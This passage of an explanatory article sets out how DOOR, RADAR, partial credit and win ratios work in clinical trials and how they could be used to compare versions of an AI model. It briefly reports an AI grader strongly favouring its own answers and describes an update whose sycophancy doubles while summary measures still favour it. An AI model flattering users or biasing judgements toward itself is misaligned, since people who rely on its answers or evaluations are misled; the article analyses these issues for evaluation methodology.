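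An existing scale can also be applied to a finished trial. CAMERA2 tested whether adding a second antibiotic to standard therapy helped people with drug-resistant *S. aureus* in the blood. *Combination of Antistaphylococcal β-Lactam With Standard Therapy Compared to Standard Therapy Alone* reports a reanalysis of the trial using a previously validated DOOR scale. Patients on the combination had a 54.5% probability of a worse outcome than patients on standard therapy alone, with an interval of 48.9% to 60.1%. The estimate favors standard therapy alone, but the interval includes 50%, so the result doesn't rule out that the two treatments are equal.

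### Partial credit

Ranking shows that one category is better than another but not how much better. On a scale of "well", "alive with a side effect" and "dead", the step from a side effect to death counts for no more than the step from well to a side effect. With partial credit, investigators set the size of each step by giving the best category 100 points, the worst 0 and each of the others a score in between. They then compare the average scores of the two arms.

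The SOCRATES trial shows what the scores add. It compared ticagrelor, an anti-clotting drug, with aspirin in 13,199 people who had just had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Within 90 days, 6.7% of patients on ticagrelor and 7.5% of those on aspirin had a stroke or heart attack or died. The hazard ratio was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.01), so the trial did not establish that ticagrelor was better.

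Evans, Knutsson and colleagues later reanalysed the data in *Methodologies for pragmatic and efficient assessment of benefits and harms*, using five DOOR categories. In the table, "non-disabling event" means a non-disabling stroke, a heart attack or a major bleed.

| Category | Ticagrelor (6,589) | Aspirin (6,610) |
|---|---|---|
| Survived, no event | 6,124 (92.9%) | 6,089 (92.1%) |
| Survived, one non-disabling event | 147 (2.2%) | 171 (2.6%) |
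| Survived, more than one non-disabling event | 6 (0.1%) | 11 (0.2%) |
| Survived, disabling stroke | 244 (3.7%) | 281 (4.3%) |
| Died | 68 (1.0%) | 58 (0.9%) |

The DOOR probability was 50.4% (interval 49.9% to 50.8%) and the win ratio was 1.11 (interval 0.98 to 1.26), both with a p-value of 0.096. About 86% of pairs tied, and the net benefit was only 0.8 percentage points.

For partial credit, Evans and colleagues merged the two categories of non-disabling events and tried several scoring keys. Each row below gives the difference in average score between the arms, and a positive number favours ticagrelor.

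| Credit for a non-disabling event | Credit for a disabling stroke | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 | −0.07 to 1.72 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.47 | −0.17 to 1.12 |
| 68 | 38 | 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.87 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.39 | −0.35 to 1.13 |
| 100 | 100 | −0.15 | −0.49 to 0.18 |

The key of 68 and 38 comes from a study of how patients and physicians in the United States and Japan tolerate the risks of anticoagulant drugs. The last key gives full marks to every survivor, so it compares deaths alone, and there the sign changes. Compared with aspirin, ticagrelor had 0.825 points more of its patients in the top category, 0.431 fewer with non-disabling events, 0.548 fewer with disabling strokes and 0.155 more deaths. With $a$ and $b$ as the two intermediate credits, written as fractions of full marks, the difference in average score is

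$$0.825-0.431a-0.548b$$

Setting this to zero gives what Hamasaki and colleagues call the "tipping boundary", the line between scoring keys that favour one treatment and keys that favour the other. If a non-disabling event loses no points, aspirin comes out ahead only if a disabling stroke keeps more than about 72 of its 100 points. Few people would score a disabling stroke that high, so the direction of the result is fairly robust to the choice of key. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, since all five intervals include zero.

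People also disagree about the order itself. Evans and colleagues cite data suggesting that patients regard some very severe strokes as worse than death, and a key that fixes death at zero cannot represent this. A key also gives all events in a category the same credit. The SOCRATES scale scores a heart attack and a major bleed equally, just as a count of failed behaviour dimensions would score a false statement and an overlong answer equally.

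Scoring also cannot account for an outcome that the scale omits. The DOOR categories included major bleeding but not minor or minimal bleeding. In the separate safety analysis, minimal bleeding affected 7.6% of patients on ticagrelor and 3.6% on aspirin, and minor bleeding affected 1.1% and 0.7%. Evans and colleagues say that investigators must still analyse each component. AstraZeneca, which makes ticagrelor, paid for their study.

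### Breaking ties by days of antibiotics

Evans and his co-authors introduced DOOR in 2015, along with a version called response adjusted for duration of antibiotic risk (RADAR). Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, so investigators want to know whether a shorter course does as well as a longer one. As in DOOR, the patient in the better clinical category wins, but RADAR breaks ties in favor of the patient who took antibiotics for fewer days. *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of methods for assessing diagnostic tests, calls this the most common tiebreaker used with DOOR.

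Evans and colleagues offered RADAR as an alternative to non-inferiority trials, which they considered large, easy to bias and hard to explain to patients. They objected that an investigator who wants to show similarity has an incentive to blur real differences, for instance by enrolling the wrong patients. They also objected that a trial with a 10-point margin can succeed without ruling out that the new treatment is 8 points worse.

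RADAR also needs fewer patients, because the tiebreaker gives nearly every pair a winner. The planners of SCOUT-CAP, a trial of 5 against 10 days of antibiotics for children with pneumonia, first proposed 800 participants and a non-inferiority margin of 5 points. After reviewers questioned the margin and whether the trial could recruit so many, the planners redesigned it around RADAR, with eight clinical categories and 360 participants, which gave it a 90% chance of detecting a DOOR probability of 60%.

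In the paper's 26-patient example, each arm has four successes without adverse effects, five successes with them, and four failures. The DOOR probability is therefore 50% on clinical outcomes alone. The new arm reaches 64.8% because it wins 53.5 of the 57 clinically tied pairs when they are compared on days of treatment.

### How a worse cure rate can win

Suppose a standard course of antibiotics cures 90% of patients and a new, shorter course cures 85%. For simplicity, assume that patients are either cured or not cured, and that every patient on the new course takes antibiotics for fewer days.

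| Result of the pair | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| New patient cured, control not | 0.85 × 0.10 | 8.5% |
| Control cured, new patient not | 0.15 × 0.90 | 13.5% |
| Both cured | 0.85 × 0.90 | 76.5% |
| Neither cured | 0.15 × 0.10 | 1.5% |

Without the tiebreaker, the new course wins 8.5% of pairs and loses 13.5%, so its DOOR probability is 47.5%. With the RADAR tiebreaker, it also wins all the ties, which are 78% of pairs. It then counts as better in 86.5% of pairs, although it leaves 50% more patients uncured.

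Making clinical outcome the first priority does not prevent this. No patient can win on duration after losing on cure, but 78% of pairs tie on cure, and the shorter course wins all of those. In this example, the cure rate could fall from 90% to 45% and the shorter course would still win 50.5% of pairs. With cure at 85%, winning just 54% of the ties on duration is enough to bring the DOOR probability above 50%.

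The smaller sample makes the loss harder to detect. With 180 patients in each arm, an ordinary test would detect a true fall in cure rate from 90% to 85% only about 30% of the time.

*Response Adjusted for Days of Antibiotic Risk (RADAR)* (2017) tested this danger on data from a real pneumonia trial, in which one antibiotic strategy was non-inferior to another. RADAR gave that strategy a 60.3% probability of a better ranking with five clinical categories and 58.4% with eight. The researchers then simulated increasing numbers of deaths in the favoured arm. The conventional analysis no longer showed non-inferiority when the death rate was 1.125 times that of the other arm, but RADAR still showed superiority until the ratio reached 1.25 with eight categories and 1.5 with five. Using eight categories helped because it left fewer ties for antibiotic duration to decide, but it required 89% as many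 patients as the non-inferiority design, compared with 38% for five categories.

Phillips, Morris and Walker (2015) had already questioned the method in the letter *DOOR/RADAR: A Gateway Into the Unknown?* In *Reply to Phillips, Morris, and Walker*, Evans, Follmann and colleagues (2015) called it a new paradigm and welcomed thorough evaluation of its strengths and limitations in different settings. The original paper had acknowledged that a large cut in antibiotic use could offset a worse clinical outcome. It recommended also analysing the clinical outcome and each component, and reducing the influence of duration where necessary. It conceded that a trial large enough for the ranked comparison might be too small to test a component.

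That remedy works only if someone acts on the additional analyses. *Study protocol for a randomized clinical trial to assess 7 versus 14-days*, the plan for a trial of antibiotics in bloodstream infections, makes DOOR with RADAR the primary outcome and DOOR without it a secondary one. Readers will therefore be able to see how much of any advantage comes from duration, but the primary result will still include the effect of duration.

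Speed or cost would work the same way as a tiebreaker between two versions of an AI model. In medicine, assuming that the new arm wins every tie is extreme, because some patients on a short course end up needing a longer one. The assumption is quite realistic for models, since a version that is cheaper to run is likely to be cheaper on almost every prompt. If correct answers fell from 90% to 85% and the cheaper version won every tie, it would win 86.5% of comparisons between randomly chosen answers, for a win ratio of 6.4. Requiring a minimum saving to break a tie would change little if the saving consistently exceeded that minimum.

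Partial credit would show the trade-off between accuracy and expense. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0, a correct answer from the new, cheaper version scores 100, and a correct answer from the old version scores slightly less. The update comes out ahead only if the deduction for the extra expense is more than about 5.6 points. If a developer sets the deduction at 1 point, the old version averages 89.1 and the new one 85.

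## Comparing two model versions answer by answer

Trial investigators compare patients on outcomes that they choose and rank from clinical experience. A developer applying the win ratio or DOOR to a model update has to decide what to compare instead of patients, which behaviour dimensions to count, who grades them and which matters most.

The closest published precedent appears to be *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used win statistics to compare four AI products rather than two versions of one, and gave a separate result for each dimension. No published study appears to have put the dimensions in a hierarchy or sorted models' answers into DOOR categories. The terms "win ratio" and "win odds" can mislead, because AI researchers also use them for other things. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and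 Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025), the "win-ratio" is a score for ranking many answers after comparing each with all the others. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), "win odds" refers to a test of how well a statistical model predicts the winner of a vote.

### One result for each dimension

Feng and colleagues took 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026, and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The raters were 149 practising physicians, who read questions from their own specialties, each with two unlabelled answers side by side. For each pair, they said which answer was better, or that the two were about equal, on each of five dimensions.

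The study used net benefit as its main result for each dimension and cites the 2012 paper that introduced the win ratio. The table compares each system with the other three. The figures are net benefits in percentage points, from physicians who saw the answers without citations.

| | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
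| Clinical utility | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |

OpenEvidence won on every dimension, so almost any order of importance would favour it. The order would matter between Claude and Gemini. On accuracy, physicians preferred Gemini to Claude in 28.5% of comparisons and Claude to Gemini in 26.4%, and rated the two equal in about 45%. If accuracy were tier 1, those tied pairs would pass to the next dimension, and the verdict would depend heavily on which dimension that was. The table doesn't show which model would win overall, because it doesn't report how Gemini did on clinical utility among the pairs that tied on accuracy. All the study's ratings are published, so anyone could work out a ranked result.

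OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, and the questions came from its own users. Only 149 of the 12,000 invited physicians completed the evaluation. No author is affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence also led among physicians who had no account with it, and on questions from HealthBench, an independent test set, although its advantage in accuracy fell to 14.1 points on that set. The study's design matters more here than its ranking of the products, because it shows that specialists can compare models' answers in pairs, dimension by dimension, at a realistic scale.

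### Unit, dimensions and grader

The simplest unit to compare is a single answer, and Feng and colleagues kept to single answers by leaving out questions from the middle of a conversation. But some behaviour appears only over many turns. A model that politely corrects a false belief once may give in when the user repeats it, and emotional reliance takes time to develop. The whole conversation is a better unit for those dimensions, but it is harder to compare because the user's second message depends on the first answer, so two versions given the same starting prompt soon produce different conversations.

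Taking the user as the unit comes closest to a trial but has the same main limitation, since someone who has read one version's answer cannot react to the other as if for the first time. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes a partial solution. A developer would record the answer a user saw, another answer the model could have given, and how likely each was. Because chance decided which one appeared, each exchange is a small experiment, and many of them together show how a feature such as friendliness affects what users do. The estimate also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the feature in that model's answers, so if friendlier answers contain fewer facts, it measures both changes at once. A developer deciding on an update needs that combined effect, but the estimate cannot show which dimension caused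 it.

Whatever the unit, the confidence interval has to account for several answers from one user or several ratings of one question. Feng and colleagues did this by resampling whole questions with all their ratings.

The developer also has to choose the dimensions, which can overlap. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) uses a model to mark answers as better, worse or equal to a reference answer on seven criteria, including safety, linguistic correctness and conciseness. Feng and colleagues found that length affected ratings of both accuracy and completeness. GPT-5.5's net benefit on accuracy was +2 points when its answer was longer and −23 when it was shorter. Longer answers may really be more accurate, but physicians may also have found them more convincing. In a hierarchy that includes both accuracy and completeness, a preference for length could affect the result at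 more than one tier.

The grader can judge each answer alone or two answers side by side. With 1,000 answers from each version, an unmatched analysis has a million pairs, too many for anyone to read. Marking each answer separately takes only 2,000 judgements, and a computer can then compare the marks. Feng and colleagues preferred side-by-side comparison, citing evidence that it is more accurate than scoring answers against a fixed list of criteria. Comparing answers side by side works best when they respond to the same prompt.

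Models cost less than physicians as graders, but they are not neutral. Feng and colleagues asked the three general-purpose models to repeat the physicians' task with the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but much less on the rest. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and −1 a reversed one, agreement averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical utility. A developer who grades an update with one of its own models risks a similar bias, though it isn't clear which of two related versions would benefit. Even an unbiased grader makes random errors, which can change the result.

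### Preference votes and undeclared weights

Most comparisons of AI models ask for one overall preference, which avoids having to put outcomes in order. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, report over two million votes on more than 150 models in the site's first year. They note that ties are frequent and that earlier work counted each as half a win and half a loss, as the DOOR probability does.

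A vote reflects everything the voter cared about, but voters don't state how much each thing mattered, so researchers can only estimate it afterwards. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web, fits a statistical model to estimate how features such as length and the number of citations relate to winning. It treats the winner as the answer that suited the user, not as the correct one. In a check of 100 votes, three experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), people chose answers that were slightly longer and warmer in tone, but no single feature explained their choices.

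The weight people give each quality also changes with the subject. In Chatbot Arena data, *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that people asking about computer science cared most about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, while those asking about the arts cared more than others about engagement and creativity. A model's preference win rate could therefore rise because the mix of prompts changed, or because the new version flatters users more, and the win rate alone would not show why.

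When a model does the judging, the developer can at least write the priorities into its instructions, though published instructions vary in how fully they do this. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) names correctness, relevance, helpfulness, clarity, coherence and style, without ranking them. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) puts following the user's instruction first, then lists other qualities with harmlessness at the end, and forbids ties. In *mR3* (2025), the judge considers safety, helpfulness, relevance and conciseness in that order, but then gives a single verdict on overall quality. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) comes closest to a strict hierarchy because its instructions require a more helpful but less correct answer to lose. It calls safety a "constraint" but doesn't explain how to judge a pair in which the more correct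 answer is less safe.

All these instructions still leave the trade-off to the judge. With a declared hierarchy, the grader reports only whether an answer was harmful, failed the task or was sycophantic, and a fixed rule turns those reports into wins and losses. Anyone can see which tier decided each pair, or recalculate the result with the tiers in a different order. But the rule is rigid, so a trivial difference on tier 1 outweighs any difference below it, and a sensible voter would sometimes disagree.

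### A worked example

An invented update shows the arithmetic. A grader marks every answer yes or no for severe harm, task failure and sycophancy, and the hierarchy takes them in that order. The new version is better on the first two and worse on the third:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: severe harm | 2% | 1% |
| Tier 2: task failure | 20% | 15% |
| Tier 3: sycophancy | 5% | 10% |

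Assume the three faults occur independently, so a sycophantic answer is no more likely than any other to fail the task. The comparison is unmatched, meaning every answer from the new version is compared with every answer from the old one, whatever the prompt.

The new version wins on tier 1 when the old answer was harmful and the new one was not, which happens in 0.02 × 0.99, or 1.98%, of pairs. It loses in 0.01 × 0.98, or 0.98%. The other 97.04% tie and go on to tier 2, where the new version wins 0.20 × 0.85, or 17%, of the pairs that get there. More generally, let $q_k$ and $p_k$ be the old and new rates of the fault on tier $k$. Then

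$$\text{wins on tier }k=q_k(1-p_k)\prod_{m<k}t_m \qquad \text{losses on tier }k=p_k(1-q_k)\prod_{m<k}t_m$$

where $t_m=p_mq_m+(1-p_m)(1-q_m)$ is the chance that two answers tie on tier $m$, either because both have the fault or because neither does.

| | Wins | Losses | Still tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 1.98% | 0.98% | 97.04% |
| Task failure | 16.50% | 11.64% | 68.90% |
| Sycophancy | 3.10% | 6.55% | 59.25% |
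| Total | 21.58% | 19.17% | 59.25% |

The win ratio is 1.13 and the net benefit is +2.4 percentage points. The DOOR probability, with eight categories that follow the tiers, is 0.512, and the win odds are 1.05. All four measures favour the update, although sycophancy has doubled.

With 1,000 answers from each version, the 95% confidence interval around a net benefit of +2.4 would run from roughly −1.4 to +6.2. With 10,000 from each, it would narrow to about +1.2 to +3.6.

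Here 59% of pairs tie, whereas *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found a clear preference in 78.8% of a set of Chatbot Arena votes on creative and real-world prompts. Yes-or-no grades can produce more ties than votes because they cannot separate two answers with the same faults, while a voter may prefer one for its style. Versions of one model are also likely to tie more often than unrelated models, since *Similar Models, Broken Odds* finds more ties between related models.

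### Giving both versions the same prompt

A doctor would like to know whether a particular patient will do better on the new treatment than on the old one. In a standard two-arm trial nobody can find out, because each patient receives only one of them. The win ratio compares different patients instead. Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretational Challenges of the Win Ratio in Analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, use an example called Hand's paradox to show that the answer to one question can contradict the answer to the other. It has three patients, with a known outcome for each under both treatments, and higher numbers are better:

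| | New treatment | Old treatment | Same patient compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 6 | loss |
| Patient 2 | 3 | 2 | win |
| Patient 3 | 5 | 4 | win |

Comparing each patient's new outcome with their own old outcome gives two wins and one loss, a win ratio of 2. Comparing every new outcome with every old one gives nine pairs. The new outcome 1 beats none of the old ones, 3 beats only 2, and 5 beats 2 and 4, so there are three wins and six losses, a win ratio of 0.5. The new treatment is better for two of the three patients, but a randomly chosen new outcome is worse than a randomly chosen old one two-thirds of the time.

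A trial cannot show which situation it is in, because no one knows how patients would have fared under the treatment they did not receive. A developer can find out by replacing the three patients with three prompts and comparing both versions' answers to each one. This matched comparison is the main advantage that models have over patients, and it suits an existing user, who would ask whether the new answer is better than the one the old version would have given.

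The matched win ratio still needs care because, like the unmatched one, it doesn't measure the size of a loss. In Hand's paradox, one patient loses five points and the other two gain one point each, so the average outcome falls from 4 to 3. This change in the average is the same however the pairs are formed. If the patient who lost five points were a prompt about a medicine overdose, a matched win ratio of 2 would be a poor reason to release the update.

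Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing it at random according to the probabilities it calculates for every possible next token. Suppose that an update changes nothing, and that both copies of the model fail any given prompt 20% of the time. If each copy answers every prompt once, the new one will on average win on 16% of prompts and lose on another 16%. These wins and losses are all due to chance, so none of them shows that the model got better or worse at any prompt.

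One remedy is to remove the randomness. Feng and colleagues did this by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of token, to zero. That makes a test easier to repeat, but it measures only one answer to each prompt. A harmful answer that appears once in a hundred attempts may never turn up, though users would still see it. Sampling several answers to each prompt takes more computation, but it gives an estimate of how often each version fails on that prompt.

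Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, have both models use the same random numbers to choose their tokens, so identical copies would give identical answers and always tie. For any two models, sharing the random numbers reduces the variance of the difference in their scores by twice the covariance between the scores, so the more the two tend to succeed and fail together, the fewer answers an evaluation needs. On multiple-choice computer science questions, comparing two small Llama models took 40% fewer samples to reach the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

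Sharing the randomness also changes the win ratio. Suppose the versions are compared only on task failure, the old one fails 20% of the time and the new one 15%, and every prompt carries the same risk. If the versions sample independently, the new one wins 17% of pairs and loses 12%, a win ratio of 1.42. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that when a model can give only two possible answers, the better model never loses under shared randomness. In the example, the new version would then win 5% of pairs and lose none, so the win ratio would be infinite. The net benefit is 5 percentage points in both cases, because for one yes-or-no dimension it equals the difference between the two failure rates, however the developer pairs the answers.

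With several tiers, even the net benefit depends on the pairing. If sharing worked equally well on all three dimensions of the example update, and the dimensions stayed independent, the totals would be:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent randomness | 21.6% | 19.2% | 59.3% | 1.13 | +2.4 points |
| Shared randomness | 6.0% | 4.7% | 89.3% | 1.27 | +1.2 points |

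The rates of harm, failure and sycophancy are the same in both rows, but the share of pairs that tie on the first two tiers rises from 69% to 94%, so more pairs are compared on sycophancy. The win ratio improves while the net benefit halves. A developer therefore has to fix both the hierarchy and the pairing method in advance. Otherwise, it could choose whichever method gave the more flattering figure.

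Corvelo Benz and colleagues found the same effect in practice when they had GPT-4o judge answers to 500 Chatbot Arena questions. An 8-bit version of a Llama model, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, tied with closely related models between 11% and 24% more often when they shared randomness. The original and the 8-bit version shared first place when answers were independent, but the original ranked first alone with shared randomness.

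The method requires access to both models' token probabilities, and the models must share a token vocabulary. A developer comparing two versions of its own model can meet these requirements more easily than an outsider comparing two companies' products. Shared randomness also stops helping in a conversation once the user's messages to the two models differ.

### When the test mixes kinds of prompt

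An unmatched comparison has a further problem because it mixes easy and hard cases. Thomsen and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large groups of patients. The new treatment raises the average outcome from 50 to 55 in one group and from 60 to 65 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5 around each average. The win ratio is 3.17 within each group but falls to 2.18 when all the patients are compared together.

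Nothing about the treatment has changed, only the comparisons:

| Patient on the new treatment | Patient on the old treatment | Chance that the new treatment wins |
|---|---|---|
| Average 55 | Average 50 | 76.0% |
| Average 65 | Average 60 | 76.0% |
| Average 65 | Average 50 | 98.3% |
| Average 55 | Average 60 | 24.0% |
| All four, equally common | | 68.6% |

Half the pairs now compare patients from different groups, and their results depend largely on which group each patient came from. The new treatment wins only 61% of those pairs on average, compared with 76% of pairs within a group. Statisticians call a measure non-collapsible when its value for the whole population can differ from the value that every group shares, as it does here. The net benefit has the same weakness. It falls from 52 points within each group to 37 overall.

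A test set for a language model is usually a mixture of this kind. Suppose all the task failures in the example update came from the hardest quarter of the prompts, where the old version failed 80% of the time and the new one 60%. The failure rates across the whole test are still 20% and 15%, and the unmatched win ratio on task failure is still 1.42. If both versions answer the same prompts, with independent randomness, the new one wins 32% of the hard pairs and loses 12%, and the easy pairs all tie, so the matched win ratio is 2.67. The net benefit here is 5 points under both methods because task failure is a single yes-or-no outcome.

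Matching by prompt removes the dilution, as does comparing answers only within a category of prompt and then combining the results. Neither method determines how much each category should count. If an update improves answers about code and worsens answers about medicine, its overall win ratio will depend on how many prompts of each kind the developer put in the test. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds that rankings of models for particular languages and tasks give more lopsided win probabilities than rankings based on random groups of votes, which suggests that a single overall ranking can blur real differences.

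## How a regression disappears inside a favourable verdict

In the invented update, sycophancy doubled from 5% to 10% of answers, yet the win ratio, net benefit, win odds and DOOR probability all favoured the new version. Algebra shows why, and how much worse sycophancy could have become before any of these measures favoured the old version.

### How much each tier counts

As in that example, assume independent yes-or-no faults and an unmatched comparison, with old and new failure rates $q_k$ and $p_k$ on tier $k$. For the pairs that reach this tier, the share won minus the share lost simplifies, because the product of the two rates cancels:

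$$q_k(1-p_k)-p_k(1-q_k)=q_k-p_k$$

Among the pairs that reach a tier, then, the net benefit is just the fall in that tier's failure rate. A pair reaches the tier only if it tied on all the higher ones. With $t_m$ as the share of pairs that tie on tier $m$, the overall result is

$$\text{net benefit}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{m<k}t_m\Big)(q_k-p_k)$$

The product in brackets is the weight of tier $k$. *Utilizing Win Ratio Approaches and Two-Stage Enrichment Designs for Small-Sized Clinical Trials* (Wang, Chen and Gwise, 2025) gives the probabilities of winning and losing for a hierarchy of death and then hospitalization, and their difference is the same formula with two tiers.

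For the example update, it works out like this:

| | Fall in failure rate (points) | Weight | Contribution to net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | +1.0 | 1.000 | +1.0 |
| Task failure | +5.0 | 0.970 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | −5.0 | 0.689 | −3.4 |
| Total | | | +2.4 |

(The contributions add up to 2.4 before rounding.) The weight of 0.689 is the share of pairs that tied on both severe harm and task failure. Nobody chose it, and it would change if the rate of either outcome changed.

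The hierarchy also does little to protect its top tier. A developer who puts severe harm first presumably thinks it far worse than a failed task, but a point of severe harm has a weight of 1 and a point of task failure has a weight of 0.97. If severe harm had tripled, from 2% to 6%, while task failure fell from 20% to 15% and sycophancy stayed at 5%, the net benefit would be −4 points from severe harm and +4.6 from task failure, or +0.6 overall, and the win ratio would be 1.03. The hierarchy settles which version wins a particular pair, but a rise in the worst fault counts for little more than an equal fall in a lesser one.

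When faults are rare, nearly all pairs tie on every tier and all the weights are close to 1. The net benefit is then almost the plain sum of the changes in failure rates, the unweighted total that the hierarchy was supposed to replace. When faults are common, the lower tiers get much less weight. If both versions show each fault in half their answers, each tier leaves half the pairs tied, so the fifth tier has a weight of one-sixteenth.

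Real faults also tend to occur together. An answer that agrees with a user's false belief is both sycophantic and wrong. The formula must then use the failure rates among pairs that tied on the higher tiers, which can differ from the overall rates. If we consider only the last two tiers of the example and assume that every sycophantic answer also fails the task, sycophancy can decide a pair only when both answers fail, and both fail in 3% of pairs. Among failed answers, sycophancy rises from 25% to 67%, so the tier contributes about −1.3 points, compared with about −3.6 if the faults were independent. Part of the harm from sycophantic answers is already counted as task failure, but task failure fell overall, so the doubling of sycophancy has almost no effect on the result.

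### How far the damage can go

With the other rates fixed, sycophancy could rise from 5% to about 13.5% of answers before the net benefit reached zero. Any smaller rise still gives a favourable verdict, and a larger evaluation only makes that verdict look more certain. With 4,000 answers from each version, the 95% confidence interval for the net benefit of +2.4 points runs from about +0.5 to +4.3. This excludes zero, so the developer could truthfully report a statistically significant improvement. In the same answers, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in sycophancy would be 3.9 to 6.1 points. The evidence for the regression is much stronger than the evidence for the improvement, but the net benefit alone doesn't reveal the regression.

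If the first tier has no ties, the lower tiers have no effect on the win ratio. Suppose a developer ranks a numerical quality score first and severe harm second, and no two answers get the same score. If the new version wins 55% of pairs on the score, its win ratio is 0.55 divided by 0.45, or 1.22. No pair reaches the second tier, so severe harm could rise from 1% of answers to all of them and the win ratio would still be 1.22.

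Clinical trials have a milder version of this problem. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (2025) reports simulations in which a continuous outcome, such as a test score, tended to dominate the analysis when it was at the top of the hierarchy, leaving the outcomes below it with little influence. Thomsen and colleagues describe an extreme case with death at the top. Everyone in the control arm dies slightly earlier than the patients on the new treatment, but every patient on the new treatment first suffers a severe non-fatal event and no control does. The new treatment wins because its patients live slightly longer, and the severe events don't affect the result. They add that analysing the time to a patient's first event would have similar problems.

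An obvious precaution is to put severe harm on tier 1, where no higher tier can hide it. But a rare harm decides few pairs. Suppose it rises from 0.1% to 0.3% of answers, and the new version wins 55% of the pairs that tie on harm and loses the other 45%:

| | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| All lower tiers | 54.78% | 44.82% |
| Total | 54.88% | 45.12% |

The overall win ratio is 1.22, the same to two decimal places as it would be if harm had not changed. On harm alone the win ratio would be 0.33, a clear warning, but it barely affects the overall figure because thousands of other pairs are decided on less serious outcomes. Harm could reach about 9% of answers, roughly ninety times the old rate, before the overall win ratio fell to 1. With 4,000 answers from each version, the developer would expect about four harmful answers from the old version and twelve from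 the new, and an ordinary test on harm alone would miss that difference about half the time.

### Trials whose parts disagreed

TRILUMINATE, a trial of a catheter repair for the heart's tricuspid valve, shows the same arithmetic with real patients. The trial compared 175 patients given the repair with 175 on drug treatment alone. It ranked death or valve surgery first, then hospitalization, then an improvement of at least 15 points after a year on a questionnaire about symptoms and daily life. The table gives the results for each tier, with net benefits from Pocock and colleagues.

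| | Repair | Drug treatment | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 16 patients | 18 patients | +0.8 |
| Hospitalization for heart failure | 0.21 per patient-year | 0.17 per patient-year | −3.0 |
| Questionnaire improved by 15 points | 73 patients | 39 patients | +14.4 |

The overall win ratio was 1.48, with a confidence interval of 1.06 to 2.13, so the trial succeeded on its main measure. On the first two tiers together, the net benefit was −2.2 points. In a trial this small, that could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that the repair harms patients. But the favourable result came entirely from the questionnaire. Patients knew whether they had received the repair, and Pocock and colleagues ask how much this affected the patients' answers.

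The formula roughly explains why the questionnaire mattered so much. Scores improved by 15 points in 42% of patients with the repair and 22% of the others, a gap of about 19 points. That gap contributed 14.4 points of net benefit, so its weight was about 0.74. Roughly three-quarters of pairs must therefore have tied on death, surgery and hospitalization and been compared on the questionnaire, the bottom tier.

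The lower tiers carried even more weight in DAPA-MI. The trial gave dapagliflozin, a drug for diabetes and heart failure, or a placebo to 4,017 people who had had a heart attack but had neither condition. The investigators originally planned to count cardiovascular deaths and hospitalizations for heart failure. Too few of these occurred, so before they knew the results for each arm, they switched to a hierarchy of seven outcomes: death, hospitalization for heart failure, heart attack, irregular heart rhythm, type 2 diabetes, a doctor's grading of heart-failure symptoms, and a weight loss of at least 5%.

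DAPA-MI's win ratio was 1.34 (interval 1.20 to 1.50), and its published conclusion was that the drug brought significant "cardiometabolic" improvements. The hazard ratio for the original outcome was 0.95 (interval 0.64 to 1.40), which shows no sign of an effect. None of the first four tiers contributed more than 0.3 points of net benefit in either direction. Diabetes and symptom grade added about 1.5 points each, and weight loss added nearly 5. Pocock and colleagues doubt that the analysis captured a meaningful benefit, since doctors already knew that the drug reduces weight. The win ratio mostly measured weight loss, the least important outcome on the list, although it did not hide a harm.

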